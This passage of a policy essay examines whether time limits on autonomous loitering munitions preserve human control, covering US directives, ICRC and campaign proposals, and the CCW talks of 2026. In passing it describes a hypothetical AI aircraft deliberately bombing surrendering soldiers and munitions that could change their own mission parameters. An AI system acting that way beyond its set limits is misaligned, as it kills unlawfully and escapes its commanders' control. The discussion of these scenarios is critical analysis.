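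Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about changes to the directive because he trusts the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders do have good reasons to want reliable weapons, since a munition that attacks the wrong vehicle is wasted and may kill their own troops. This incentive is probably weaker when the people at risk are civilians on the other side, and weaker still when an army is short of time and the weapon is cheap. But Horowitz also argued that Congress could usefully write into law that humans are central to decisions to use force.

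### The revisions of 2026

Two documents from 2026 bear on whether American policy will continue to treat the launch decision as the point of human control. The first is a revised version of the targeting doctrine, the official procedure by which the armed forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved the revision in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified but not public, and outsiders know of it through Bloomberg's account, carried by NDTV.

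A new chapter on the future suggests that the speed of warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also envisages a shift to AI starting actions while people monitor, which could undermine the launch view. That view accepts a strike with no person involved at that moment because a person decided to launch the weapon. If software starts the attack and a person only watches, the argument loses the human decision it depends on. The effect on the launch view therefore depends on whether "actions" includes launching weapons or only earlier steps, such as flagging a possible target for an officer to consider.

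Other passages in the doctrine, however, warn against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. They acknowledge "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, although the doctrine does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area, whatever automated tools they use. A commander who sets a munition's target profile, area and expiry is exercising that kind of responsibility.

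The second document is National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. Its 90-day deadline for an updated Directive 3000.09 fell on 3 September, and it orders annual reviews after that. The White House text does not mention the timeframe clause. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could cover parts of the senior review. It also requires AI to be "controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed.

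That definition requires more than a well-considered launch. Nobody can monitor or correct a munition that has lost its link, however carefully someone chose its limits. An update that took the definition literally would have to require either a working link or an onboard means of correction, such as an automatic abort. The memorandum can be read to support such an update, but also one that puts speed first and could loosen the existing checks.

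Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, expected the second. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried rewrite could weaken testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He praised the existing directive for ensuring that weapons operate within a limited area and can be stopped. He was concerned about civilian harm and friendly fire. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident in an allied country, so that the ally would restrict American use of its bases or airspace.

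In his letter, Gallego does not reject the view that the decision to launch is the human control. Most of his objections concern the safeguards that make a launch decision worth trusting, especially testing against an enemy who tries to deceive the weapon. He also told NOTUS, more broadly, that taking people out of the decision to kill makes it easier to go to war. He asked for answers by 26 June, and had received none when NOTUS spoke to him about a week after he sent the letter.

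A search in early December 2026, three months after the deadline, found neither the text of an updated directive nor any news report that the Pentagon had issued one. An updated directive may exist without being public, as the targeting doctrine does, so it is unknown whether the timeframe clause survives.

The Pentagon is meanwhile setting up forces that would use such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems to begin initial operations.

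In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would put the directive's review process into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the bill as an attempt to spell out what "appropriate" judgment requires. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures and near misses, which would make it easier to check whether launch decisions work as intended.

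NOTUS, by contrast, found that the bill fell short of explaining what human judgment would look like. Both descriptions are fair, because the bill lists features a weapon must have but does not state how much a commander must know before launching it, or how long that knowledge must stay accurate. The supervision requirement could still take American law beyond the launch view if Congress expects supervision to continue when the link fails. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and in the summer of 2026 Liang considered the Senate text's final passage uncertain.

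## The view that a time limit leaves no person in the loop

People who hold this view focus on the strike rather than the launch. Someone launched or laid the weapon earlier, but when it fires, nobody is judging whether it is right to kill the person in front of it. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023), no person takes part in deciding whether to use force or against whom.

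A shorter engagement window reduces the number of deaths but, on this view, each remaining death is still one that no person considered. Suppose a batch of munitions that hunt people would kill ten people with a 30-minute timer and one with a 3-minute timer. The shorter timer saves nine lives, but the tenth person is still killed without anyone having considered that death.

The philosopher Peter Asaro gives the strictest version of this view in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). He wants a treaty built on the principle that nobody may take human lives without "an informed and considered human decision" about those lives "in each and every use of force". Pressing a button does not meet this standard unless the person has time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and is accountable for the result. He writes that a poorly trained operator who approves targets as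 fast as a screen lists them may be no better than an automaton.

### What the campaigners want to prohibit

*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, proposes a treaty with two narrower bans. One covers autonomous weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and the other covers those that target people. The treaty would permit other autonomous weapons, subject to rules that keep them under meaningful human control. Those rules could require operators to understand the weapon and be able to intervene, and could restrict its targets, its area and how long it operates.

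The campaigners therefore want to ban weapons that hunt people and mostly to regulate the others, so a time limit matters in their proposal only for weapons aimed at things. A munition that searches for tanks for 20 minutes could be lawful if its users met the other conditions, but one that searches for people would be unlawful even if it ran for only 20 seconds. In its review of the American directive, Human Rights Watch also accepted that looser rules "may be legitimate" for local defences that intercept incoming objects.

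Human Rights Watch counts at least 129 countries in favour of negotiating a binding treaty. It wants a forum that decides by vote, unlike the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW's 2026 review conference left open whether its own text would be binding.

### A person as a sensor pattern

The dignity argument explains why the campaigners draw the line at targeting people. Human Rights Watch argues that a target profile for humans, built on proxies such as weight, heat or sound, reduces people to data points, and that a machine kills without being able to understand what a human life is worth. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) recounts that Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, called the use of force by unmanned systems in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". That charge is probably easier to defend in law enforcement than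 in war, where soldiers have long killed enemies they never saw.

The obvious reply to the argument is that war already involves anonymous killing. The philosopher Robert Sparrow takes this reply seriously in *Robots and Respect*, although he supports a ban on autonomous weapons. He begins with Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war, what we do to an enemy must be aimed at him as a person. When a machine picks the target, nobody seems to have that relation to the person it kills. But an officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates doesn't know whom she will kill either, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Sparrow concedes that if people can use those weapons and still respect their enemies, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon seems able to do so too.

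Sparrow falls back on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead soldier no suffering, yet nearly everyone regards it as wrong because it expresses contempt. Sparrow thinks most people see sending a robot to kill in a similar way, and he cites a public opinion survey that found strong hostility to it. He admits that relying on convention leaves the case against these weapons "much weaker than critics might prefer".

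A reply in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. Sparrow had partly anticipated this argument, noting that the comparison may make people less comfortable with mines and long-range missiles instead of more comfortable with robots. That is a fair point about mines, which many states have given up, but few people want to abolish artillery. Another problem with the appeal to convention is that the objection would fade if the public got used to the weapons.

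*Crimes of Dispassion* offers a version of the argument that depends less on public opinion. It argues that autonomous killing dehumanises the people who use the weapons as well as the people they kill, because official authorisation and routine wear down moral restraint. Researchers could in principle test that claim by studying drone crews. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, lists dignity as one of several reasons for a prohibition and notes that other scholars have criticised relying on it. Dignity is probably too weak a reason to support a ban alone.

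### Who answers for the death

In the earlier paper *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death. A dead soldier's family is entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He considers blaming the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine, and rejects all three. The more independently the machine acts, the less fair it is to blame the people who built it or sent it, and it is hard to see how anyone could hold a machine responsible.

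Few time-limited munitions resemble that aircraft. A loitering munition that compares radar signals with a list has no reasons of its own, and the officer who launches it knows roughly what it will do. Sparrow later accepted that some weapons then in development probably had no agency, and could therefore be seen as carrying out the intentions of whoever commanded their use. For weapons like these, defenders can say that the commander remains responsible, and they are right about blame. A commander could even announce beforehand that she will answer for every strike.

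The reply is weaker for munitions whose recognition software learned from data in ways its users cannot follow. Human Rights Watch expects that it would be difficult to convict an operator for the unpredictable actions of a machine he or she could not understand, and that there would be further obstacles to suing its developers.

The argument also concerns who decides to kill, not only who can be blamed. Antipersonnel mines contain no artificial intelligence, yet Sparrow objects to them because no one takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed. A court might convict an officer who mined the path to a school, but nobody would have decided to kill the particular child who walked there. Asaro makes a related point about the chain of command. A commander can pass the duty to judge an attack to a subordinate, who is another responsible human and whom the commander must then oversee, but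 cannot pass it to a munition.

The claim that a shorter window leaves each killing unchanged is too strong. An officer who releases a munition for 30 seconds over a trench she is watching can foresee who will die almost as well as a soldier with a rifle can, but she cannot do so once the munition has been active for half an hour. As time passes, her intention applies less and less to the individual deaths.

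### What can change before the strike

International humanitarian law forbids attacks on people who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they have clearly surrendered or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. A person can gain this protection within seconds, for example by dropping a rifle to surrender.

*Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow 2015) explains why recognising surrender is hard for a machine even if it can tell soldiers from civilians. A weapon might identify a soldier by detecting body heat close to the radar reflection of a gun. To recognise surrender, it would also have to register that he has put the gun down, left cover and raised his hands, and work out what he means by it, since the signals vary with the circumstances. Sparrow's later article adds the cases of a gravely wounded soldier, who may look much like one lying in ambush, and a warship that is afloat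 but has no working guns.

Civilians raise a similar problem. They lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and Asaro reviews the ICRC's three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause a certain level of harm, cause it directly, and be designed to support one side against the other. The last condition excludes, for example, someone who uses force in self-defence against an unlawful attack. A sensor can detect that a person is holding a weapon, but whether the person is defending a home or joining an assault depends on the situation and on intention.

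Part of this argument is out of date. Sparrow wrote in 2015 that the best computer vision of the day could not reliably recognise objects from a moving sensor in natural light. In 2021 Kayser reported that neural networks and better sensors had widened the range of targets that weapons could recognise. Human Rights Watch still thinks a machine is unlikely ever to read people as well as a person does, but forecasts about the limits of AI have a poor record. Judging meaning and intention is a harder problem for machines than recognising objects.

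Time matters even more here than it does for responsibility. Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight" leash from weapons on a "long" one by how much opportunity they have to operate independently between release and impact. He concludes that failing to recognise surrender need not rule out a weapon if its targets have only a brief chance to surrender before it hits them. A gunner likewise does not break the law if a soldier raises his hands two seconds before a shell lands and is killed. Sparrow adds that long gaps remain controversial.

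### If the machine kills fewer civilians

Defenders of autonomy say critics compare machines with an ideal soldier. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose case Sparrow sets out, points to the conduct of American soldiers in Iraq and argues that a machine could do better, since it would not be afraid or angry and could accept more risk to itself before firing. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly presents modern autonomous weapons, despite their limitations, as a step towards less brutal war. Waiting for a person can also lead to civilian deaths, if a rocket reaches a town or if an army whose munitions need a working link shells the area instead.

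Sparrow answers that the proper standard for protecting civilians is perfection. He argues, rightly, that an army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse itself by pointing out that other armies kill three. But for every hundred combatants killed, the difference is ten civilian lives, and an army that rejects the machine on principle has to justify losing them. Sparrow thinks only someone who cares only about the number of deaths would find the machine's better record decisive. He also gives little weight to evidence that some civilians in Pakistan preferred drone strikes to ground operations by their own army, because a choice between two threats to one's life is hardly free.

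Asaro tries to avoid the trade-off by arguing that if software can tell civilians from combatants better than soldiers can, armies should use it to advise soldiers and leave the decision to them. This is a good answer when a person has a working link and enough time. It does not help with a jammed munition or a missile four seconds away, the cases defenders of autonomy usually have in mind. Arkin's comparison also has a weakness, because it concerned what machines might do someday. A fair test would need civilian casualty rates for autonomous and human-approved strikes in similar conditions.

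### A limit that someone can change

The final argument is that a time limit may not be permanent. If software sets the limit, an update can lengthen it, and the next owner can ignore it. Directive 3000.09 requires a new review when a change to the algorithm makes a weapon substantially different, but Human Rights Watch points out that the United States loses exclusive control of any weapon it exports.

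According to Kayser, a person watching a video feed approves each Mini Harpy strike, but the manufacturer already offers a "fully autonomous" option too, which most likely means attacking without approval. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian companies developing target recognition and navigation as standalone software that fits many different drones. A time limit built into one airframe does not carry over when such software is installed on another.

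Policy can also loosen. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that a January 2026 Pentagon memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. That may overstate the memo's effect, since a Pentagon official was still citing the directive in June. Ukraine has stronger reasons than almost any country to drop such rules, yet Small Wars Journal reports that it prohibits fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. The same report quotes a drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who wants the rules changed.

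The spread argument, however, also applies to weapons that require human approval. Software usually enforces that approval too, so an update could remove the approval step as easily as it could lengthen a timer. The limit that best resists tampering is a small battery or fuel tank, which restricts how long the weapon can operate.

Asaro's case for a ban does not depend on making tampering impossible. He notes that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions did not eliminate either weapon, but made them harder to produce profitably and to use without repercussions. A rule that a person must decide on each attack may be easier to defend than a time limit, because a government can always find a reason to extend 20 minutes to 40.

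### People, crews and empty machines

The four arguments do not reach the same weapons, and only some of them lose force when the window gets shorter.

| Argument | Aimed at people | Aimed at crewed tanks or ships | Aimed at uncrewed radars or drones | Does a shorter window weaken it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Yes | Disputed | No | No |
| Responsibility | Yes | Yes | Only for bystanders | Yes |
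| Judgment | Yes | Yes | Only for bystanders | Yes |
| Spread | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Crewed vehicles are the difficult case. A munition that destroys a tank may kill everyone inside, and nobody chose those people individually. The campaigners can reply that the weapon matched the shape of a tank and did not classify human bodies, so the crew died as they might have from any anti-tank missile. This exemption is harder to defend under Sparrow's version of the dignity argument, which concerns respect for the enemies whom the weapon kills. He grants that tanks, ships and aircraft are much easier to identify than fighters in a city. But their crews can still surrender, and a munition that searches for tanks may be unable to detect this.

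The boundary between the two kinds of target may also be easy to cross. Kayser reports that the manufacturer of the Blowfish, an armed Chinese helicopter drone, says the drone's recognition system can identify vehicles, drones or people. Changing one setting could turn a weapon like that from an anti-materiel munition into an anti-personnel one.

### A few seconds on a target that a person picked

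Terminal lock is the hardest case for judging how much the time limit itself matters to these critics. On the Ukrainian drones that the Kyiv Independent describes, the pilot clicks on a target before jamming cuts the link, and nobody can approve or stop the attack in the last seconds of flight.

Most of the critics would probably accept this. Sparrow wrote that "fire and forget" weapons which pursue their target to a limited extent raise no ethical questions beyond those of other modern long-range weapons. Asaro did not count drones with laser-guided missiles as autonomous, because people still controlled all the targeting and firing decisions. Both wrote before Ukraine's drones had terminal lock, but the pilot's click appears to be the specific, deliberate decision that Asaro demands. The click is also a human input, and Human Rights Watch defines autonomous weapons as ones that select and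 engage targets on the basis of sensor processing "rather than human inputs".

The International Human Rights Clinic may be harder to satisfy. It prefers the word "control" to "judgment" because control includes both the mental judgment and the physical act. A pilot whose link has failed has made the judgment but can no longer act on a change of mind. But the same is true of anyone who has fired an artillery shell, a weapon the clinic does not propose to ban.

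Whether the campaigners accepted such a weapon would depend more on whether the pilot chose its target than on how long it flew by itself. They would still object to a drone that spent ten seconds searching for any human figure, but not to one that spent ten seconds flying to a particular truck. If the drone lost the truck and chose another by itself, it would be selecting targets, however little time was left. The critics would also have reason to watch what developers do next. Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that works on this kind of guidance, still hopes that full autonomy will multiply Ukraine's drone forces "by a factor of 100".

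## The view that time is one of several limits the law must set

People who hold the middle view agree with the campaigners that the law should ban some autonomous weapons outright. They also agree with American officials that an army may sometimes launch a weapon that finds its own target, but they don't want to let each army decide how to limit that weapon. They want a treaty to require limits on how long and over what area the weapon operates, how often it can strike, what it can strike and in what surroundings. A person would also have to be able to supervise it and switch it off.

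### What the Red Cross would ban and what it would limit

The ICRC (2021) set out the best-known version of this view in a position paper. Its main recommendation, as reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering, is that states should regulate the weapons they do not prohibit through a combination of limits. Duration is only part of one of these limits: "limits on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use".

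The list has hardly changed since. In its current position paper, the ICRC asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target humans directly and those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. All others would face limits on target type, duration, scale and area, and armies could use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. A shorter paper from the ICRC (2026) lists the same limits. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Laurent Gisel of the ICRC stressed in August 2026 that the organisation was not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons.

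Under these rules, a munition that hunts for naval radars over empty sea for an hour could be lawful, but not one that hunts for tanks in an inhabited village for even a minute, or for people anywhere. The M86 would probably be illegal too. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This would cover tripline mines like the M86, however short their timers, if the treaty counts mines as autonomous weapons, as the ICRC does.

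Much of this proposal would turn existing military practice into law. The ICRC reports that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and almost all have an operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. The proposal would therefore barely affect a ship's missile defence but would heavily restrict a munition that searches inland. The ICRC warns that militaries are loosening these practices, which is why it wants a treaty soon.

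Human Rights Watch proposes a treaty with a similar structure but has less confidence in limits set in advance. It told the CCW's expert group that such limits become less effective the further ahead people set them, and that people should exercise control at the time of the attack (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The ICRC also wants supervision, but its position allows a user to decide in advance if they can judge every strike the weapon might make.

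### Why a time limit needs the others

The 2020 study by SIPRI and the ICRC sorts control measures into three types. The first restricts the weapon itself, for example its targets, where it operates and for how long. The second changes the surroundings, for example with warnings and barriers that keep civilians away. The third lets an operator watch the weapon and intervene.

A timer restricts only the weapon, so it cannot keep a farmer off the road or alert an operator when one arrives. It keeps working if the communication link is lost, but an operator can then no longer supervise the weapon. Even if both the timer and supervision fail, a roadblock reduces the number of people who could be hurt. One reason to combine limits is that if one fails, another may still protect people.

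The ICRC also argues on legal grounds that, because the user cannot know which strike will happen, the user must be sure beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for the whole engagement window. People can judge this only if there are few possible outcomes. A shorter window reduces the number, but a munition that may attack any vehicle in a busy town can still produce more possible outcomes in five minutes than anyone could review.

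Target type also matters because some objects are likely to remain lawful targets for longer than others. The law treats some objects, such as tanks, warships and military radars, as military "by nature", while others are military only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A tank that is a lawful target at launch will usually still be lawful to attack half an hour later, but the bus may not be.

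Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all military bus trips under way at any moment end within the next 20 minutes. A bus that was carrying soldiers when the munition was launched then has an 84 per cent chance of still carrying them after 5 minutes, but only a 35 per cent chance after 30. A 30-minute timer might therefore be reasonable for a munition that attacks tanks in an empty area and reckless for one that attacks buses in the same area, even if both recognise their targets perfectly. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, rather than look for a shorter timer for buses.

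This restriction would prevent an army from sending an autonomous munition after a civilian pickup truck that fighters had fitted with a machine gun, although the truck is a lawful target while they use it that way. The army would need a weapon whose operator picks that truck. This is a serious disadvantage for an army whose enemy fights mainly from pickups and jams radio links.

### Different levels of control for different weapons

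The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini structure the middle view differently in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They argue that no single level of human control suits every weapon and every use, and they use a scale of levels. At the strictest level, a person deliberates about each target. At lower levels, software selects the target, and a person either must approve it or has a limited time to veto it. At the lowest level, the weapon attacks with no human involvement.

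Their default is the strictest level of human control. States could agree to allow less control for particular weapons and uses, but only if people could still stop the weapon from carrying out an unlawful attack, be held legally responsible for what it does, and make the moral decision themselves. A ship's defence against incoming missiles is an obvious candidate for an exception, since nobody has time to deliberate about each missile.

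The main advantage of this scheme is that it puts the burden on whoever wants less control. An army that wants a munition to search alone for half an hour must first persuade other states to list that use as an exception, whereas a list of limits would let it use any weapon that arguably meets them. A drone with terminal lock would probably meet the default, because its pilot has already picked the object. A Harpy would need an exception, and a sensible exception would include a maximum duration.

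Getting states to agree on the exceptions is difficult. A state that builds such munitions has little reason to accept a ban that applies until other governments agree to an exception.

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts focus on loitering munitions in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023). They want binding rules that preserve direct, real-time human assessment of specific targeting decisions. They also want limits on how long and over what area the munitions can operate, controls on the environments in which armies use them, and a ban on machine learning and other unpredictable AI in their targeting functions.

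Even when a person assesses each of a munition's targets, a time limit restricts how much harm the munition can do if that assessment fails. Bode and Watts therefore treat duration as a supplement to human assessment rather than a replacement for it, which makes their position closer to the campaigners' than the ICRC's is.

### Why nobody names a number of minutes

None of these proposals sets a time limit in minutes, mainly because the right limit depends on the place. A search time that is safe over farmland may be far too long over a town.

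A legal maximum could also act as permission. If a treaty allowed 30 minutes, an army that ran a munition over a market for 29 minutes would have an easy defence. A maximum short enough to protect people in the market might also rule out a longer search over open sea that endangers nobody.

A specific time limit would also be hard to negotiate. Loitering munitions differ so much in endurance that almost any figure would restrict some countries' products but not others', and in a forum that decides by consensus, the countries whose products were restricted could block it.

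These reasons are good but not conclusive. The CCW's 1996 rules on mines set time limits in days, so its members can agree on numbers. Agreement was easier in that case because the rules covered one kind of weapon that stays where it lands. States could try the same for a narrow class, such as munitions that search for vehicles over inhabited land. They could also set a default limit, such as ten minutes, after which the munition would have to stop unless a person with up-to-date information renewed its permission to attack. An attack within those ten minutes could still be unlawful.

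### Whether a limit without a number can bind anyone

One commander might give a munition a 25-minute timer because soldiers have closed the road below for half an hour, while another might allow four hours because the battery lasts that long. Both would comply with a law that only required armies to "limit duration".

The rule works better if it gives the purpose of the limit, as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) does. Under the 18 December 2025 version of this text, a draft that the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) was working on, states should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, "including by limiting or otherwise restricting the scale of the operation". Scale here "includes the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements".

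This makes the second commander's position much harder to defend. An investigator could ask what he knew about traffic on the road in the third hour. If he knew nothing, he could not have anticipated the effects, and the timer was too long. The test is also more demanding than the timeframe clause in American policy, because a careless commander can intend a four-hour search without being able to foresee its results.

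Lawyers are used to rules that set no number, such as proportionality, which armies must still obey. But such rules are most useful after an attack, when someone investigates, and much less useful to an engineer who wants to know how long a timer the law allows. Even an investigator would have little to examine without a record of what timer the commander set and why. A treaty could address both problems without setting a time limit itself. It could require the user to choose a limit before launch, write down the reasons and use a weapon that stops when the time is up.

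Article 36 told the expert group that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" is an overarching shorthand that needs more specific obligations to give it substance, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. A limit on duration is one of the few possible obligations that an engineer can build into a weapon.

The larger problem in the December draft is that the clause on duration uses the word "should", so a government that ignored it would break no rule. A stronger sentence in the draft prohibits the use of these weapons if their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as international humanitarian law requires. A four-hour search over an unfamiliar road might violate that. But this prohibition depends on existing law, so a government that reads existing law loosely could read the prohibition loosely too.

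The expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had the same problem with a paragraph on refraining from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He removed it. In the session transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have.

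### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

Government experts discussed these weapons informally in Geneva from 2014 to 2016, before the CCW's members set up the formal group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's latest mandate, from 2024 to 2026, was to agree on "elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

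The adopted wording on duration may differ from the December draft, because delegations kept changing the text until the final evening. Two days later, AFP reported that the text was not yet public (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Comments by delegates and the ICRC on the successive versions give a partial picture.

The December draft listed five measures for ensuring human judgment and control. Besides the clause on duration, one measure would have confined the weapons to "a defined perimeter" and to "military objects". The July version had four measures, and the ICRC complained that the restriction to objects that are military by nature had been dropped. The ICRC still considered the July version a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty, and urged states to keep the detail in the remaining measures.

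Some detail did disappear. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records Austria complaining that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice. That guidance may have included the clause on duration. But France did not mention duration when it listed the missing elements, so the clause may have survived in some form.

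The December draft would have barred a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. How long the weapon may search is one of those parameters. France listed limits on such changes among the subjects the adopted report does not cover. Without them, a munition could in principle extend its own search beyond the 20 minutes a commander had set.

The group did agree on which weapons the elements describe. Hours before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair put on record that a system's capabilities matter, not the purpose its makers designed it for. He also interpreted "specific group of targets" much as American policy does, to mean that people must have identified the particular group themselves. Under this reading, a weapon that picks from a class of targets counts as autonomous.

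A commander who orders a munition to attack "any tank in this valley for 20 minutes" has not chosen its targets, so the elements would cover the munition even with these limits. That alone would not make it illegal, but its users would need to show adequate human judgment and control.

How much the elements add to existing law is disputed. Türkiye declared before their adoption that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that sentences containing "must" only reflect duties a state already has. On that reading, the elements would give Türkiye no new duty to shorten a timer.

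### What governments wanted next

The report left the next step to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November. At the preparatory meeting in September, governments disagreed mainly about whether to start negotiating a treaty. Türkiye had already stated its position in the expert group.

| Government | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| Russia | No new restrictions or prohibitions; each state chooses its own forms of human control; the expert group remains a place for discussion |
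| United States | Several more years of work, with more sessions, on how existing law applies; voluntary exchanges about national practice |
| Türkiye | No step towards a legally binding instrument |
| India | Enough time for further deliberation; no stigma for new technologies; no parallel rules elsewhere |
| China | A mandate that everyone can accept |
| France | Possibly a mandate to negotiate, but would accept another that commanded consensus |
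| Switzerland | A legally binding instrument, perhaps combined with political commitments |
| South Africa | A clear mandate to negotiate, inside the CCW |
| Austria and Panama | Negotiations on a new protocol, which would bind the states that joined it |

Russia told the meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, while the American delegation praised the agreed text and discussed what it would take "to develop an instrument", including subgroups on legal and technical questions. But Al-Monitor had reported in March that both countries opposed new binding rules because they considered existing law sufficient.

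Austria and Panama then joined Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand in proposing that the conference start negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Human Rights Watch and two other groups called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

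Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that more than 70 states, 66 of them members of the CCW, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. The UN General Assembly had already affirmed in resolutions in 2023 and 2024 that existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved another resolution. The ICRC, quoted by Anews, described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument.

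These counts measure different things, because a state can vote for a resolution that calls for an instrument without wanting that instrument to be binding. General Assembly resolutions also do not oblige states to negotiate. Still, 163 states are a large majority of the UN's members, which suggests that the main obstacle is a small number of states and the consensus rule. The vote is much weaker evidence of how many of the 163 would accept a strict limit on duration.

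### What the Review Conference decided

The conference ran from 16 November 2026 to the early hours of 21 November. It gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal status. The instrument could be a binding protocol. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

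LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) cites the Guardian as reporting that Russia obstructed stricter limits and dragged out the talks, and that the United States also declined to support binding rules. Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, even though it is at war and its companies build drones with terminal lock. But a protocol of the kind the ICRC wants would not affect most of those drones, because a pilot picks their targets.

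Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The result is somewhat better for treaty supporters than a simple extension, because the group must now produce an instrument and address its legal status. But they did not get the commitment to binding rules or the one-year deadline they asked for, and any member can still block the final text.

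In *Lowest Common Denominator*, Geith (2026) studied bargaining in the CCW and found that several great powers consistently oppose new regulation, while weaker states form coalitions to gain influence. Consensus rules normally push negotiators to make concessions and converge, but Geith found that great-power opposition and coalition-building together hindered that process in the CCW.

Supporters of firm limits could take the issue to a forum that decides by vote, as Human Rights Watch wants. The states that joined could then agree on a binding duty to limit duration, and perhaps on default times for particular weapons. Russia and the United States would probably stay out. Several governments warned in September against moving the talks away from the CCW, including South Africa, which favours negotiations. If the talks stay there, the expert group has until the end of 2028 to finish its text.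 In the meantime, how long a munition may search depends on existing humanitarian law and each army's own rules.

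## Whether one human decision can cover every strike in the window

When a commander launches a munition to search for 20 minutes, it is unclear whether her decision covers every strike it could make or whether a person must still judge the strikes after launch. States have not yet agreed on binding new rules for these weapons, so the answer has to come from existing law. That law regulates attacks, but lawyers disagree about what counts as one attack when a weapon finds its own target.

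### What Articles 49 and 57 require

Most of the relevant rules are in a 1977 treaty, the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I). Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A munition's strike is an act of violence, but the definition does not settle whether the launch is already part of that act, or whether several strikes after one launch count as one attack or several.

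Article 57 sets out the precautions. People who plan an attack, or make the decision to carry it out, must take all feasible steps to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm. Among targets that offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

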